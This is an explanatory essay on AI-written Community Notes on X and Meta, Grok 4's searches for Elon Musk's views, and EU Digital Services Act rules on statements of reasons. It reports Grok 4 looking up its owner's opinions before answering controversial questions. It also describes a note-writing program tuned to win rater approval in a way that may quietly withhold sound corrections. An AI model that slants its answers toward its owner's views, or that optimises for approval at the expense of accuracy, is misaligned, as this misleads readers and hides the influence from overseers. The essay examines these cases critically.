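*Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposed letting AI programs write notes as long as only people rated them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. The rating form shows raters which notes a program wrote.

Two studies seem to disagree on whether X displays AI notes more often than human ones. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute think tank, Purnell (2026) analysed all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1 percent of the AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human ones.

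Timing explains much of the second result. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, most of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the scoring program lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Purnell's figures have a different weakness, which is that AI writers and people choose different posts.

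The reasons raters ticked are more informative about soundness. Raters credited the AI notes with good sources more often (58 percent versus 51), called them biased or argumentative less often (15 percent versus 22), and called the two kinds incorrect about equally often. Their main complaint about the AI notes was that many were unnecessary (37 percent versus 26), often because the program had corrected a joke or an opinion.

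Since February 2026, people have also been able to suggest changes to Grok's drafts, which Grok then revises. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that the drafts improved most when someone challenged their main claim. X still displayed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, mainly because too few people rated them.

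### Writing for the raters

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), all members of the Community Notes team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their program, Community Writer, wrote 52 percent of the notes displayed on X in June 2026. That month it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which X displayed about 3,600.

X trained one of the program's two writing models on what people had previously found helpful. A separate model predicts whether raters will approve each draft. Another program checks incoming ratings every minute and can delete a note after three ratings if it seems likely to fail. There are also checks on evidence. For example, if a note says that a post uses an old photograph, the source must contain that exact photograph.

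These filters select for approval rather than soundness. A program that learns from past ratings would probably learn to avoid correcting claims like the one about Los Angeles, however good the evidence against them. Each displayed note could still be a sound argument, but readers would not know which corrections the program had withheld, or why. X has published the program's code and prompts, which let researchers find out how it chooses in general but do not record the searches behind any particular note.

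For months, few people knew who ran these writers. In May 2026, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* attributed them to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In October, after the team had published its paper and code, DiResta's *Briefing* (2026), written with two Indicator journalists, reported that X itself ran six accounts that had written over 90 percent of AI notes in September. Those six had also written 55 percent of all displayed notes.

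Miller and colleagues write that their program uses only the public interface and has the same limits as everyone else on how many notes it can submit. DiResta and the journalists point out that outsiders have to pay for Grok and for access to X's posts, while X's engineers get both for free. People still decide which notes appear. A reader who has checked a note's sources doesn't need to know that X wrote it, but X's role matters to someone asking which posts get corrected, including those of X's owner, Elon Musk. The fact-checkers' code of principles requires an organisation to disclose relationships like this.

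### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's posts

xAI released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025. Before answering, the model displayed its searches and a running commentary on what it was doing. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions.

In *Grok* (2025), the independent researcher Simon Willison reports reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked the chatbot for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, commented that it was "looking at his views to see if they guide the answer", and answered "Israel". *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) describes the same behaviour when the news agency AFP asked whether people should colonise Mars. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that it also happened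 with questions about abortion and US immigration, but not with a question about the best type of mango.

Willison found no mention of Musk in xAI's standing instructions to the model, which told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Publishing these instructions would therefore not have revealed that the model searched for Musk's views, unlike in the earlier case, when xAI told Grok to ignore certain sources. Willison guessed that the model linked itself to xAI and xAI to its owner, Musk, and so looked up his views when asked for its own opinion. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in an Associated Press report, *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, thought the model had probably treated the question as asking what xAI's leaders believed.

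xAI confirmed the behaviour and gave much the same explanation as Willison. By 13 July it had changed the instructions, with a comment that relying on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and it promised a fix to the model itself. On 15 July it added that answers must come from the model's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Its statement gave no test results to show that the searches had stopped.

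These questions asked for opinions, so they were not fact-checks, and a one-word answer contains no argument. Suppose instead that someone had asked whether immigration had raised crime in a certain city, and that Grok had read Musk's posts and then answered accurately with police figures. A reader who checked the figures and looked for contrary evidence would have lost nothing on that question by not knowing that Grok had read the posts. Most readers would do less. If the police published separate figures for recorded offences and convictions, Grok might have chosen the set that fitted Musk's view. Knowing that Grok had read his posts would give readers a reason to look for the other set, and to be careful the next time they asked about something on which Musk has strong opinions.

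xAI and the public would have lost more. Users found the fault because they could see the searches, and xAI changed its instructions after they published what they had found. If Grok had displayed only well-argued answers, people might have noticed a slant after comparing many of them, but they could not easily have traced it to searches for one man's posts.

The display is still not a faithful explanation. The list of searches records what the model did, and the commentary is the model's own account, but neither shows that Musk's posts changed the answer. Testing that would require removing those posts from the search results and asking the question again many times. The answer also varied when nothing was removed. In another user's run, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long reply with a table of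 arguments for both sides.

These reports also don't show how often Grok consulted Musk's views. Willison describes four runs, three of which searched for them, but people are more likely to post a surprising result than a dull one. A proper estimate would need hundreds of questions, chosen in advance and each asked several times. The case was also unusually easy to spot because Musk's name was in the search query. A model that had absorbed the same leaning in training would have run no such search, so the known cases probably overrepresent influences that leave a trace.

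In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had repeated misinformation when asked about fake images and false claims, sometimes after Full Fact had published an article on the subject. These cases show that a chatbot can miss a good argument that is already available, but not how often this happens.

### What Meta's notes show

Meta has copied the design of X's Community Notes. Its notes appear as a label at the bottom of posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Contributors in the United States write and rate them, and Meta's *Community Notes* page describes early tests in 16 Latin American countries. As on X, a note appears only if contributors who normally disagree with each other find it helpful, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*. Readers see the argument, but not the searches behind it, the writer's reasoning or any measure of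 confidence. Grok 4's display showed more of its process, but no group of raters had checked its answers before people read them.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts access to their post because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The statement must include "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" (as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*) and disclose any use of automated means in the decision.

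The words "relied on" mean that the statement should give the real reasons, as American loan-refusal notices should. Suppose a platform's phrase-matching model flags a post claiming that unemployment is at its lowest in 50 years, and the platform makes the post harder to find because its terms forbid false claims. If the platform's statement cited the 3.8 percent rate, it would give a sound argument that the post was false. But it would misreport the facts behind the decision, because the platform had relied on the words "lowest in".

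The article covers a fact-check only when the platform restricts the post because of it. A platform that adds a note beneath a post but leaves it as visible as before does not have to provide a statement. The same is true when Grok answers that a post is false, or when a newspaper publishes a fact-check on its own website. Restrictions on payments also count, so a platform that withheld advertising money from posts with notes might have to explain why.

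Even when the article applies, the statement goes to the person who wrote the post, not to readers of the fact-check. The platform must disclose that it used automation, but the provision on automated means does not require it to explain how a model weighed the evidence. How much detail the statement must give about the facts is also open to dispute. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights group, argued in a 2025 complaint against Facebook that users must be able to understand the key factual basis for a decision.

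Platforms also submit their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Its summary page lists 3.8 billion statements over six months, with 43 percent of the decisions fully automated. The most common ground is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which an outsider can learn very little about why a particular post was restricted.
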